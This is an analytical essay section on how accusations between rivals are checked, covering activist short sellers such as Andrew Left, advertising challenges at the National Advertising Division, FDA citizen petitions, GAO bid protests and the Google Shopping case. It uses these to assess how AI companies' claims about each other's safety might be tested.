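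A price rebound does little to prove that a fraud accusation was false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one accusation in five is false, and that the price rebounds after 60% of the false accusations and 25% of the true ones. Out of 100 accusations, 32 would then be followed by a rebound, close to the third that Ahn and colleagues observed. Of those 32 accusations, 20 would be true and 12 false.

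A company's share price can rebound after a true accusation, either because investors overreacted at first or because the company issued a convincing denial. In August 2019 the analyst Harry Markopolos accused General Electric of accounting fraud, and its shares fell 11% in a day. The company rebutted the report and the price recovered. The SEC investigated anyway, and in December 2020 General Electric agreed to pay $200 million to settle charges related to issues that Markopolos had raised. The recovery was a poor sign of the report's merit, though Brendel and Ryans, who describe the case, think the market's first reaction is on average a good one.

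The two sets of findings need not conflict, because they concern different accusers. Mitts studied authors who could abandon a name, while Ahn and colleagues studied campaigns by activists whose record investors could look up. In Benabou and Laroque's reputation model, an accuser has to protect his credibility only if people can connect his next report with his last. A real name may not be necessary for this, since a pseudonym built up over years is also worth protecting. Anonymous authors wrote 56 of the reports that Brendel and Ryans collected, and anonymity made no detectable difference to how companies responded or what happened to them. But every critic in that sample had published at least twice under the same identity.

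### The conviction of Andrew Left

Andrew Left, the founder of Citron Research, had one of the longest track records among activist short sellers. The Wall Street Journal reviewed 111 of his reports from 2001 to 2014 and found that 90 of the shares were lower a year later, with an average fall of 42% across all of them. In 2015 he accused the drug company Valeant of using sham transactions to inflate its sales, and its shares later lost more than 90% of their peak value. But he was badly wrong about Shopify, an e-commerce company. In April 2019 he predicted that its share price would halve within a year. By January 2020 it had passed $500 and he had given up the bet.

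In July 2024, federal prosecutors charged Andrew Left with running a securities fraud scheme, 17 further counts of securities fraud and lying to investigators, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Andrew Left*. They revised the indictment in February 2026. Shortly before the trial in Los Angeles, the judge dismissed the charge of lying because prosecutors should have brought it in Florida, where Left had allegedly made the statements, according to Law360's *USA v. Left*. Seventeen counts remained. On 1 June 2026, the jury convicted him of the scheme and 12 counts of securities fraud. It acquitted him of the other four counts, each of which concerned his trades in a particular company.

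*Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California, 2026) describes how Citron's founder, Left, carried out the scheme. He chose a company, prepared a striking commentary and took a position before publishing it, often with cheap options that would expire within days. He placed orders to close the position as soon as the price moved a little, then published a target price far beyond the price at which he planned to get out. Prosecutors say he made at least $21 million in profit between 2018 and 2023.

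One of their main examples was Left's praise of the chipmaker Nvidia. In November 2018 he wrote to a portfolio manager, "Do you want to make some fast money", and suggested putting together an argument that Nvidia's shares were too cheap. He bought call options, which gain value when a share price rises, and announced on Twitter that Citron was buying Nvidia. The shares stood at about $144, and he wrote that they would reach $165 before they reached $120. Within two hours, with the shares at around $150, he had sold everything he had bought before the tweet and made at least $960,000. The next day the shares were back at $144. On another occasion he called a company a fraud on CNBC and said that he had closed only a small part of his bet against it, though he had closed most of it earlier that day.

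The case against Andrew Left did not depend on showing that his research was false. Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the verdict the first successful criminal prosecution of an activist short seller to focus on his trading instead of the content of his research. It also notes that regulators later pursued some of Left's targets over fraud. At the trial, the head of a cannabis company testified that Left had published an inaccurate report on the company. Left testified that "Everything I wrote was what I believed to be true" (Law Street Media, *After Andrew Left, Short Sellers Face a New Question*).

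The prosecution argued that Left had told half-truths. He did not have to disclose his trades, but once he told readers that he was buying or shorting a share, he had a duty not to mislead them about it. Citron's disclaimer warned that he might trade at any time. Prosecutors answered that he had written "may" when he knew that he would, according to a newsletter writer who attended most of the trial and summarized their argument for Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* (2026). Prosecutors also said he had concealed his financial ties to hedge funds while posing as independent. The original indictment alleged that he had used fabricated invoices and routed payments through a third party.

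The worked example at the start of this section shows why readers might care about the difference between "may" and "will". A critic who plans to hold her bet for a year must think she is probably right. If she plans to cover this afternoon, she may still think so, but her bet is no longer evidence of it. Left published a distant target price while planning to close his position at once, which made him appear to have much more at stake in his opinion than he did.

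A quick exit doesn't prove that a critic disbelieves her own report. Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters and has publicly disputed Mitts's research, calls it prudent "risk management", and no law sets how long someone must wait to trade after speaking about a share, as Institutional Investor also reported. A small firm that is right about a fraud can go bust if the price rises before the fraud comes out.

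Judge Phillips set sentencing for 31 August 2026. Left faced up to 25 years in prison for the scheme and up to 20 years for each of the other counts. He asked for a mistrial because the jurors had filled in an outdated verdict form and had also found him guilty of lying to a federal agent, a charge no longer part of the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over 'Unusual' Courtroom Error* (2026). In the last week of August the sentencing date had not changed, and Left planned to appeal after sentencing.

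The arguments he made before the trial, which Fenwick expects him to repeat, apply well beyond his own case. He says that forcing a commentator to reveal his trading plans is compelled speech, which the US Constitution restricts. He also says that he cheated nobody out of property, because his readers received the shares they bought and the money for those they sold. Block objects that the judge's instructions to the jury borrowed a rule about half-truths from a case on companies that sell shares to the public, which owe investors duties that a commentator doesn't.

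Other short sellers have already changed their disclaimers. Muddy Waters used to say that it intended to begin covering "a substantial majority" of its bet on publication, and has since added "possibly all". Kerrisdale Capital told readers to assume that it had shorted "lots and lots" of shares just before publishing and would buy many back just afterwards. If a blunt sentence like that is enough to keep a critic out of court, the verdict puts little burden on honest critics, and their readers learn something useful. The burden will be greater if the verdict scares off the people who fund them. Some investors told Institutional Investor that they would wait for the outcome of the appeal before deciding whether to keep backing activist short sellers.

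An earlier case against Left shows how someone can also be punished for a useful warning. In 2012 he reported that Evergrande, a Chinese property developer, was insolvent and had misled investors. A Hong Kong tribunal found in 2016 that his claims were false or misleading, banned him from trading there for five years and made him repay his profits. In 2021 Evergrande signalled that it could not pay the interest on its roughly $300 billion of liabilities. That does not prove that his claims were accurate in 2012, but investors might have been better off if the regulator had used his report as a reason to inspect Evergrande's debts instead of only punishing him.

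### Short sellers and the five tests

Short sellers do fairly well on the first test, whether the accuser has information that others lack, since just over half of the reports in Brendel and Ryans's sample brought new evidence. But they get it from outside the company, and people inside usually know more. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases that someone other than the company's management exposed, employees revealed about 17%, the media 13%, industry regulators another 13%, auditors about 10% and the SEC 7%. Short sellers' role is harder to measure because most never publish. As Brendel and Ryans note, Dyck and colleagues had to infer that role from the amount of short selling. Activist reports were also rare in those years, so we can learn little from the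 study about how much activists find now.

A short seller's incentive to be accurate depends on how long she holds her bet and whether she plans to publish again under the same name. Short sellers who publish repeatedly under one name look much more reliable than those who use disposable pseudonyms, though even a good record does not guarantee that any particular report is accurate.

Outsiders can check many of the claims, because listed companies must publish audited accounts and whether a customer exists is a matter of fact. But checking can take a long time. Ahn and colleagues found that the most heavily shorted targets received bad press for longer after the accusation, as journalists and investors worked through the claims. An internal investigation is the most informative check, but it may never become public.

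In principle, a short seller who publishes false claims risks a lawsuit, a fraud charge and the money she has staked. But it is hard to prove that she knew her report was false, and in Left's case prosecutors didn't try to. They relied on trading records, which showed what he had bought and when he had sold it.

Short sellers do very well on the last test, whether anyone can act on their claims. Any shareholder can sell within minutes, and the SEC, the stock exchange and the company's auditor can all pursue the matter.

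AI companies that attack each other resemble short sellers in that they profit from the accusation, but short sellers usually don't compete with their targets. They have no customers who might lose faith in the whole industry, and no similar product whose flaws the target could expose in reply. A target can still sue them, but they have less reason than a competitor to agree to a truce. Short sellers also bet money on each accusation, and outsiders can at least partly observe the bet. An AI company that calls a competitor's model unsafe makes no such bet, so outsiders have no comparable way to tell how sure it is.

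## What happens when companies challenge each other's advertising?

Advertisers, unlike short sellers, compete with the companies they accuse, so their disputes more closely resemble those between AI companies. A company can attack a competitor's product in an advertisement or complain to an outside body about claims in the competitor's advertisements.

### Why regulators let companies attack each other

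In the 1970s, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, examined the advertising codes of trade associations and the media and found that some forbade companies to "disparage" or "unfairly attack" competitors. The commission objected in a 1979 policy statement, saying that truthful comparisons give consumers important information, encourage companies to improve their products and can lower prices. It encouraged advertisers to name their competitors and warned that it might challenge codes that stopped them.

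In the US, a company may disparage a competitor's product if the claim is true and not deceptive. The FTC took this view in a case against Carter Products in the early 1960s. A draft order would have barred the company from disparaging competing products through false pictures or demonstrations "or otherwise". The commission struck out "or otherwise" because the phrase would also have barred honest comparisons. In 1979 the commission also told self-regulatory bodies to stop demanding stronger evidence for comparative claims than for a company's claims about its own product.

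European Union law is stricter. *Directive 2006/114/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) permits comparative advertising only if it meets all of several conditions. The comparison must not mislead, and it must cover products that meet the same need. It must objectively compare features that are "material, relevant, verifiable and representative". The advertiser must not cause confusion with the competitor, take unfair advantage of the competitor's reputation or present its own product as an imitation of a protected brand. It also must not "discredit or denigrate" the competitor's products, activities or circumstances, a condition with no counterpart in the FTC's statement.

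The directive also lets courts and regulators require an advertiser to produce evidence for a comparative claim quickly, and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or too weak. They can stop an unlawful advertisement even without proof that it caused a loss or that the advertiser was careless.

### A challenge at the National Advertising Division

American companies often take these disputes to the National Advertising Division (NAD). The advertising industry founded it in 1971 amid calls for government regulation, and it is now part of the non-profit BBB National Programs. For example, T-Mobile's website listed in-flight Wi-Fi as included in its own phone plans but as costing Verizon customers $147 a month. Verizon challenged the comparison, and in February 2026 NAD recommended that T-Mobile change or drop it, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division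 Recommends T-Mobile Modify or Discontinue In-Flight Wi-Fi Claims* (2026).

BBB National Programs' *The Advertising Industry's Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (2025) sets out the rules for such challenges. Any person or organisation can file one, but a law firm can't file for a client it won't name. In the standard procedure, a company pays between $10,000 and $48,000, depending on its revenue, and then lists the claims it disputes. Partners of BBB National Programs get a discount.

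The advertiser has 15 business days to send its evidence. The challenger then has 10 to reply, and the advertiser has 10 more for a final response. NAD may then meet each side within 15 business days, and it aims to decide within another 20. If everyone uses all the time available, the process takes 70 business days, or about 14 weeks. A fast track settles simple, single-issue disputes in 20 business days. Fast-track filings nearly tripled in three years, according to the law firm Kilpatrick's summary, *NAD 2024 Annual Report*.

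The advertiser has to support its claim. According to the trade magazine Food Safety, the challenger only has to raise questions about the advertiser's evidence, not disprove the claim. This helps the challenger most when the evidence is in the advertiser's own files. For example, a competitor that doubts the claim "our filter removes 99% of particles" can make the manufacturer produce its test results, even if the competitor has never seen them.

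The advertiser may not want to hand those results to a competitor, so NAD lets it submit trade secrets in confidence if it gives the challenger a detailed summary of its methods, results and arguments. The challenger can't submit evidence in confidence. NAD returns anything the challenger wants to hide from the advertiser, so that the advertiser doesn't have to answer evidence it can't see.

NAD hears disputes only about national advertising, which it defines as paid commercial messages whose content the advertiser controls. This includes claims on a company's own website. It doesn't hear disputes about political advertising or disputes already before a court. It can also decline to review claims too technical for it to analyse meaningfully, which could exclude some claims about AI safety.

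NAD can't compel anyone to take part. If an advertiser refuses to answer or to follow a decision, NAD announces the refusal and refers the case to a government agency, usually the FTC. It may also report the advertisement to the platform that carries it. Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm, says the FTC pursues these referrals, though not always through formal enforcement. Advertisers who refuse at first often come back to NAD when the FTC might pursue their case.

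### What the challenges achieved

NAD closed 143 cases in 2025, 10% more than the year before, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026). Competitors brought 106 of them (74%), NAD's own monitoring led to 34, and public interest groups brought three. None came from consumers, who may also file but have little to gain from it.

Of the 143 cases, 24 checked whether an advertiser had followed an earlier decision. The table shows how the other 119 ended.

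| Who brought the case | Claims supported | Some supported, some changed or dropped | Claims changed or dropped | Closed without a decision | Referred to government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors | 5 | 19 | 41 | 12 | 6 |
| NAD's own monitoring | 0 | 7 | 17 | 7 | 2 |
| Public interest groups | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Excluding closures and referrals, competitors obtained at least some change in 60 of 65 cases (92%). NAD obtained some change in all 24 cases it chose itself. Competitors' complaints therefore led to changes almost as often as those of an investigator with no commercial interest.

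That is encouraging, but the 92% figure doesn't measure how often competitors tell the truth. Competitors choose which claims to dispute, and a company that must pay a large fee will tend to pick weak ones. Advertisers also lose when they merely lack proof, and some drop a claim rather than pay to defend it.

Five of the competitors' challenges failed outright, and three of those were GuruNanda's challenges to Procter & Gamble's advertising for Crest toothpaste and whitening strips. A fourth GuruNanda challenge to Crest partly succeeded. GuruNanda and Oral Essentials, another maker of whitening products, also filed complaints against each other, and each obtained changes to the other's advertising. A company that complains often can therefore be right about one competitor and mostly wrong about another.

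Two probiotic makers, JB7 and Reckitt Benckiser, also challenged each other's advertising. NAD closed both cases without a decision, in consecutive months. The rules let the two sides end a case by agreement, but NAD may also close one for several other reasons. An agreement doesn't guarantee that the claims will go unreviewed, because NAD can still take them up itself.

The cases NAD opened itself also covered practices that competitors may prefer not to challenge. Twelve concerned influencers, including some who had promoted a brand online without clearly disclosing their connection to it. A clothing company that uses the same kind of promotion has little reason to challenge a competitor for it.

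Most advertisers appear to cooperate. Twelve of the 143 cases ended in a referral to government, including four in which NAD was checking on an earlier decision. An appeal board heard eight appeals and upheld NAD's decision in each. But an advertiser may agree to a decision and then not follow it. In January 2026 the appeal board concluded that T-Mobile had failed to follow its recommendations about savings claims Verizon had challenged, as BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Review Board Finds T-Mobile Failed to Comply with Panel Recommendations* (2026) reports. Verizon had a reason to keep watching T-Mobile's advertisements after the first decision, which a busy regulator might not have done.

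### When AT&T advertised its rival's defeats

Companies that take part in a NAD case agree not to use its decisions in their own promotion. In October 2025 AT&T used them anyway in an advertisement that counted past findings against T-Mobile. NAD found that AT&T had broken the rule and demanded that it withdraw the advertisement (BBB National Programs, 2025). AT&T sued, arguing that it had never signed anything binding it to NAD's rules.

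T-Mobile then refused to answer a new AT&T challenge to claims about its 5G network's capacity, saying it could not be sure that AT&T would keep its information confidential. NAD referred T-Mobile to the FTC and state attorneys general. In December BBB National Programs withdrew its demand and AT&T dropped the suit, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Drops Ad Watchdog Suit* (2025). T-Mobile complained that AT&T had threatened to bury a small non-profit in expensive litigation.

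The rule that AT&T broke has a drawback, because "A neutral body found their advertising misleading 16 times" would be among the most useful things a company could tell a competitor's customers, and far easier to check than most attacks. But if companies could advertise every defeat of a competitor, they would have less reason to submit to a voluntary process or to give it their confidential data. NAD publishes summaries of its decisions, which preserves some of the benefit, though few customers are likely to look them up.

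### Suing under the Lanham Act

A company can also sue under the Lanham Act, the federal law on trademarks and false advertising. The law covers false claims about the advertiser's own products or anyone else's. Only a business whose sales or reputation are at stake can sue under it, so consumers misled by an advertisement cannot.

The company must show that the advertiser made a false or misleading statement of fact that deceived, or tended to deceive, a substantial part of its audience. The deception must also be likely to influence purchases, and the advertiser must have put the statement into interstate commerce. Finally, the company must have lost sales or suffered damage to its products' reputation, or be likely to, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Stockton. If the statement is literally false, courts generally presume that it deceived people. If it is true but misleading, the company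 usually needs evidence of how customers understood it, such as a survey.

A company that sues over a competitor's advertising has to prove its case, so a court can allow an unproven claim that NAD would reject. Suppose competitors dispute 100 claims. The advertisers can prove 30, the competitors can disprove 20, and the evidence on the other 50 is inconclusive. A court would reject only the 20 disproven claims, while NAD would reject those and the 50 inconclusive ones. If half of the inconclusive claims are false, NAD would remove all 45 false claims along with 25 true ones. The court would remove no true claims but would leave 25 false ones standing.

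A verdict is a poor guide to the scientific facts. In *Literally False or Merely Misleading*, Nikolaidis (2026) notes that a verdict settles only whether the party with the burden of proof met that burden with the evidence it chose to present. If a company sues over a competitor's safety claim and loses, the loss does not show whether the claim is true.

Courts never decide whether many attacks are true. They don't treat opinion as a statement of fact, so "their approach frightens us" is hard to challenge. They also excuse puffery, meaning boasts so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable customer would rely on them. "The world's most responsible company" would probably count as puffery, whereas "we test every model for 12 weeks before release" is a claim that someone could check.

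The FTC recently argued for a broad version of this exception in a case that the District of Columbia brought against four oil companies under a different law. In its *Brief of the Federal Trade Commission as Amicus Curiae*, a filing by an outsider to the case, it called the companies' advertisements about their reputation and sustainability "classic non-actionable 'puffery'". It also argued that an omission is legally deceptive only if the advertiser has stated or implied something false. If courts accept that view, an AI company could safely advertise its general devotion to safety without mentioning a failed test.

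### Do attacks inform customers?

The threat of a lawsuit can make an attack more believable. *With a Little Help from My Enemy* (Barigozzi, Garella and Peitz, 2009) models a new company whose quality buyers don't know and an established competitor whose quality they do know. The new company can advertise in general terms or compare its product with the competitor's, but if it makes a comparison, the competitor can sue.

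In a simplified version, the newcomer earns an extra $10 million if its attack convinces buyers that its product is better. If the attack is false, the competitor sues, and the court imposes a $20 million penalty with probability 0.6. The expected penalty is $12 million, so a false attack loses $2 million on average. If the attack is true, the court wrongly imposes the penalty with probability 0.1, and the newcomer still gains $8 million on average. Only a company with a better product would attack, so buyers can believe the attack without checking it.

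This signal depends on reliable courts. If they caught only 40% of false comparisons, the expected penalty would fall to $8 million. A false attack would then bring a net gain of $2 million, and buyers could no longer take an attack as proof of quality. They also couldn't do so if the victim never sued, perhaps because it feared what the other side's lawyers would find in its files. Puffery, or exaggerated boasting, carries no such penalty, so the threat of a lawsuit can't make it credible.

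Painkiller advertising offers evidence on what attacks do in practice. *Push-Me Pull-You* (Anderson, Ciliberto, Liaukonyte and colleagues, 2016) studied US television advertising for non-prescription painkillers from 2001 to 2005. The researchers recorded which competitor, if any, each advertisement targeted and how much the advertiser spent on it, so they could calculate how much each brand spent against each of the others. Tylenol, the market leader, was the main target.

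The researchers combined this spending data with a model in which each brand chooses the most profitable split of its budget between promoting itself and attacking others. From the brands' choices, they inferred where customers would go when they left a brand and how much harm each attack did. They estimated that a dollar spent on attacks did half as much for the advertiser's own image as a dollar spent on self-promotion. Attacks hurt the target more than they helped the attacker, mostly by lowering the target's perceived quality, and they substantially benefited other competitors.

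That last result gives companies a reason to attack less than they otherwise would. If Advil pays for an advertisement that puts customers off Tylenol, some of those customers may buy Aleve instead of Advil. The estimates assume that brands chose their advertising to maximise profit, and they measure what persuaded buyers, whether or not it was true.

Comparative advertisements did at least contain more to evaluate. *Information Content of Advertising* (Anderson, Ciliberto and Liaukonyte, 2013) found that comparative painkiller advertisements gave significantly more product information than advertisements that only promoted the advertiser's own brand. A doctor or a regulator can test a claim that one pill lasts longer than another.

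### What complaints missed in drug promotion

Drug companies also promote medicines to doctors, and in Britain and Sweden the industry polices much of this promotion itself. Competing companies, doctors and others can complain to an industry body, which decides whether the accused company has broken the industry's code. Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari (2015) studied both systems in *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion in the United Kingdom and Sweden 2004–2012*.

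The British body found breaches in 597 cases over the nine years and the Swedish body in 536, more than one a week in each country. Most violations concerned misleading promotion. The industry's own monitoring produced 430 complaints in Sweden, or 47% of the total, but only two in Britain, or 0.2%. Almost every British case therefore depended on someone outside the body deciding to complain.

Britain's drug market was much larger than Sweden's. Companies paid charges averaging €765,000 a year in Britain, about 0.0051% of sales, and €447,000 in Sweden, about 0.014%, which implies annual sales of roughly €15 billion and €3.2 billion. Relative to sales, the Swedish body therefore found about four times as many breaches. Swedish companies may have behaved worse, or the Swedish body may have applied stricter standards, but part of the explanation is probably that it looked for breaches nobody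 had reported.

The small charges also did little to stop repeat offenders, and reliable complaints can't do much if breaking the rules remains cheap. Across the two countries, the bodies found 46 companies guilty of at least one serious offence, and seven of them committed more than ten each.

### Only what a company advertises gets checked

Competitors are effective accusers in these systems partly because they need little inside information. Verizon knows what its own customers pay for Wi-Fi, but a company that doubts a competitor's laboratory results only has to give NAD a good reason to ask for them. The competitor is then responsible for producing the evidence. The same arrangement could help an AI company that can't see another's internal tests, provided the reviewer understood the tests.

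Challengers have some reason to be accurate because they pay a filing fee and may face the same competitor again. But a baseless challenge at NAD costs them little more than the fee and their lawyers' time. An advertiser that makes a false attack pays no damages at NAD, and its campaign may be over before NAD decides. A court can punish a false attack more severely under the Lanham Act, but the victim has to prove more.

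Someone can usually act on a successful challenge. The advertiser can rewrite the claim, television networks can refuse to air the ad, and the FTC can step in. But these actions correct only the advertisement. A company that falsely advertises that it has tested a product for a danger can comply by deleting the claim and keep selling the product untested.

If a company makes no safety claim, its competitors have nothing to challenge. Advertising rules can apply to Anthropic's 2026 Super Bowl campaign because it was paid advertising, but they would rarely apply to a remark by its chief executive in an interview. Strict enforcement may also encourage companies to replace precise promises with vague ones. A competitor's challenge can expose a missing safety test only if some other rule requires the company to state which tests it ran.

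## What happens when companies report competitors to regulators?

A regulator can do much more than correct an advertisement. It can keep a drug off the market, reopen a government contract or impose a fine of billions of euros. A complaint can therefore do a lot of good if it is true, but also a lot of harm to a competitor if it is baseless. Drug companies, government contractors and internet companies all make such complaints, with very different results.

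### Citizen petitions against generic drugs

In the US, anyone can file a "citizen petition" asking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to take or refrain from taking an action. The agency set up the process in the 1970s so that ordinary people could raise concerns. According to Corporations and Health's *A Citizen's Pathway Gone Astray*, Robin Feldman and Connie Wang studied 12 years of FDA data and found that petitions often came from drug companies that had weak arguments and would soon face a cheaper competitor.

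A generic drug is a cheaper copy of a brand-name drug that other companies can sell once the brand-name drug's legal protections run out. The maker of the copy must show the FDA that it delivers the same active ingredient to the body at about the same rate and in the same amount. The brand-name company can petition the FDA to demand more tests before approving the copy. This can be sensible, because some drugs are hard to copy and a poor copy could hurt patients. But if the FDA delays approval while it studies the petition, the brand-name company profits from the delay even if the FDA rejects its arguments.

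Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company will lose $2 million a day in profit once a generic arrives, and that a petition costs $500,000 to prepare. One day's delay would repay that cost four times over. A 150-day delay would be worth $300 million, so the petition would break even with only a 1 in 600 chance of causing one. Feldman (2020), in *The Burden on Society from Eleventh-Hour 'Citizen Petitions'*, noted that earlier research had not estimated what the delays cost society, which probably made it harder to push for reform.

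*Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (Feldman, Frondorf and colleagues, 2017) found that in some years about one in five of all citizen petitions to the FDA, including those about food and tobacco, had the potential to delay a generic drug. *Citizen Petitions: Long, Late-Filed, and At-Last Denied* (Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti, American University Law Review, Volume 66, Issue 2, 2016) examined petitions from 2011 to 2015 that asked the FDA to act against a pending generic. Brand-name companies filed 92% of them, and the FDA granted only 8%. Many of the petitions arrived shortly before the brand-name drug lost its protection.

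Competitors did far better at the National Advertising Division than at the FDA, and different incentives could explain this even if drug companies are as honest as other companies. A company gains little from challenging an advertisement unless it wins. A company that petitions the FDA can gain from the time the agency spends on it, so it has reason to file even when it expects to lose.

The petitioner also knows less than the regulator. A generic company's application is confidential until approval, so the brand-name company has to argue from general science and guess what tests its competitor ran. The FDA's reviewers have the test results, and they may already have asked for what the petitioner wants or have good reasons not to.

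Feldman and colleagues considered three kinds of remedy: a simple ban on such petitions, procedural barriers to stop them from causing harm, and penalties. Congress had relied mainly on procedural barriers. Since 2007, the FDA has been allowed to delay a generic drug because of a petition only if it decides the delay is necessary to protect public health. Congress gave the agency 180 days to answer these petitions and cut that to 150 in 2012. Petitioners must also certify when they learned of the information they rely on and who is paying them to file.

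The FDA can reject a petition outright only if its main purpose is delay and it raises no valid scientific or regulatory issue on its face. A company that wants only to cause delay can therefore avoid outright rejection by including one arguable scientific point. In 2019 the FDA published guidance on how it would identify petitions meant to cause delay, and said it would refer them to the FTC.

These reforms made it harder to delay a generic drug just by filing a petition, but companies kept filing. Every petition that Carrier and Minniti counted came after the 2007 law, and the FDA still rejected nearly all of them. A company that could gain $300 million may well keep filing even after a reform has removed most of its chance of success.

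### Protests by losing bidders

A company that loses a competition for a US government contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The protest is formally against the agency that awarded the contract, but it often exposes a fault in the winner's bid that the agency missed. In one case, the agency credited the winner with providing staff for the required 11 months, although the winner had offered them for only nine. In another, the winner left out its subcontractor's prices, and the agency improperly substituted its own estimate. GAO (2025) cites both cases in its annual report to Congress for fiscal year 2025.

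A protest usually stops the agency from awarding the contract, or the winner from working on it, until GAO decides. A losing bidder could therefore use a protest to delay a rival, much as a drug company uses a petition, particularly if the bidder holds the old contract and keeps earning money from it while the new one is on hold.

Only an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest in the contract can protest, and it generally has to file within 10 days of learning of the problem. If the agency has explained why the bidder lost, in what is called a debriefing, the bidder must file within five days to stop work on the contract. The head of the agency's purchasing office can still let the work go ahead if the circumstances are urgent enough.

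GAO must decide almost every protest within 100 days. According to GAO (2025), the 5,797 protests that went to full development from fiscal year 2015 to 2024 took 78 days on average, and the 10,945 that ended earlier took 23. If a company makes $50,000 a day from an old contract, delaying the new one by 78 days is worth $3.9 million to it, and a 23-day delay is worth about $1.2 million. GAO can therefore remove about 70% of the reward for filing a weak protest by dismissing it early.

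GAO also lets the protester's side see confidential evidence. The contracting agency hands over its records of the competition, including sensitive parts of other companies' bids. Under a protective order, only GAO-approved lawyers and consultants may read the sensitive parts, and they can't share them with the company they represent. They can find mistakes their client could only have guessed at, without the client learning its competitor's prices. In an advertising challenge, the challenger gets only a summary of the advertiser's trade secrets.

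The table shows the outcomes of protests. GAO "sustains" a protest when it agrees with the protester, and the sustain rate is the share of protests decided on the merits that GAO sustains.

| Fiscal year | Cases filed | Decided on the merits | Sustained | Sustain rate | Closed protests with some relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,897 | 581 | 85 | 15% | 48% |
| 2022 | 1,658 | 455 | 59 | 13% | 51% |
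| 2023 | 2,025 | 608 | 188 | 31% | 57% |
| 2024 | 1,803 | 386 | 61 | 16% | 52% |
| 2025 | 1,688 | 380 | 53 | 14% | 52% |

GAO counts each protest separately, even when several concern the same contract. The unusually high sustain rate in 2023 came largely from protests over a single competition at the Department of Health and Human Services.

GAO closed 1,676 protests in 2025, and 52% of them, or about 870, brought the protester some relief. GAO sustained only 53, or 14% of those it decided on the merits. About 820 protesters therefore got relief because the agency chose to reconsider before GAO ruled.

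Neither percentage measures how often protesters were right. Agencies tend to give way when they expect to lose, so GAO decides the cases where the agency's position is stronger. The 14% therefore probably understates how many protests had merit. But an agency may also give way when it could have won, because reconsidering the bids is quicker than arguing for three months. Agencies do not report their reasons, and a protester can still lose the contract after the agency reconsiders the bids.

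A dispute over satellite terminals shows the value of a protest and the importance of the certification deadline. The US Air Force told bidders that their terminals had to be certified when they submitted their bids. ATP Gov offered a fully certified terminal for about $300 million. iGov Technologies offered one for about $180 million that would have to be modified and recertified, and the Air Force chose it. ATP protested, and GAO agreed that the Air Force had announced one standard and applied another. ATP said it would have offered a different, more capable terminal if it had known that certification could wait.

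But ATP had missed the five-day deadline, so iGov kept working throughout the protest. The Air Force then refused to reopen the competition, citing the cost, the delay and national security, so ATP lost the contract even though it had been right about the rules. The Air Force also declined to pay ATP for preparing its bid, and GAO asked Congress to pass a special bill ordering it to do so. According to GAO, this was the only case in fiscal year 2025 in which an agency declined to fully follow a GAO recommendation, and there were none in 2026.

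Congress has still worried about frivolous protests. In December 2024, it passed a law requiring GAO to propose a way to make losing protesters pay the Defense Department's costs and the contract winner's lost profits. GAO did so but advised against the idea, partly because honest companies might stop protesting or even bidding. It also said the Defense Department did not track what protests cost. The department saw little need to start tracking this, since companies protested at most 1.5% of its purchases between 2020 and 2024.

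Some arithmetic shows why GAO was worried. Imagine a bidder that would gain $2 million from a successful protest and must pay its lawyers $200,000 either way. It will protest if its chance of success is above 10%. If losing also costs it $1 million, it will protest only if

2p − 0.2 − (1 − p) > 0,

where p is the chance of success and the amounts are in millions of dollars. That requires p to be above 40%. The penalty would get rid of many hopeless protests, but also of those with a one in four chance, a quarter of which would have exposed a real mistake. GAO sketched a narrower penalty that would apply only to protests it dismissed as baseless or procedurally defective, which would do less to deter these companies.

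GAO preferred to tighten its requirements for filing a protest. The National Law Review explains that a protester could previously offer "either allegations or evidence". GAO proposed to require credible allegations supported by evidence for all protests, not only those about defence contracts.

Protests filed at GAO fell by 32% between 2015 and 2024, and those about defence contracts fell by 48%. A 2017 law gave losing bidders for many defence contracts fuller debriefings and let them ask follow-up questions. Defence contracts' share of protests then fell from 50.5% in fiscal year 2018 to 44.2% in 2024, according to Washington Technology's *Bid protests hit decade-low and undermine calls for 'loser pays' reforms* (2025). GAO thinks the debriefings may have contributed to the decline, since some companies used to protest mainly to find out why they had lost. It can't be sure, because it also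 introduced a filing fee and Congress raised the minimum size of some orders that companies can protest.

### Complaints about unfair competition

Competition authorities also rely on companies to report each other. In November 2009 Foundem, a small British price-comparison website, complained to the European Commission that Google was pushing it down in search results while promoting Google's own shopping service. Other companies complained too, including a price-comparison site owned by Microsoft. The Commission opened an investigation a year later and fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017.

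The Commission could check the complainants' claims itself. It obtained search results covering about 1.7 billion queries and found that Google placed its own service at or near the top, while even the highest-ranked competing service appeared, on average, only on the fourth page. Foundem could see its own ranking and loss of visitors, but no small website could have gathered evidence on that scale.

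Google appealed, and the EU's General Court largely upheld the decision in November 2021 (IRPA, *The Google Shopping case and the favourable treatment by a dominant undertaking*). The EU's highest court dismissed Google's final appeal on 10 September 2024 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion*, 2024). It found that Google's conduct in this case was discriminatory (Mondaq, *The CJEU confirms Google Shopping*), but it did not hold that a dominant company may never favour its own services.

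The complainants had a lot to gain. idealo (2024), another price-comparison company, welcomed the final ruling as support for its own lawsuit for damages against Google. Self-interest can also lead a complainant to withdraw. In 2016 Microsoft and Google agreed to drop their regulatory complaints against each other, a truce like those economic models predict between companies that meet repeatedly. The Commission continued its investigation because it had gathered its own evidence and other companies were still complaining.

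The case succeeded, but the fine came more than seven years after Foundem's complaint, and the final ruling nearly 15 years after it. The fine went to the EU's budget, so any website that wanted compensation for lost visitors had to sue Google separately.

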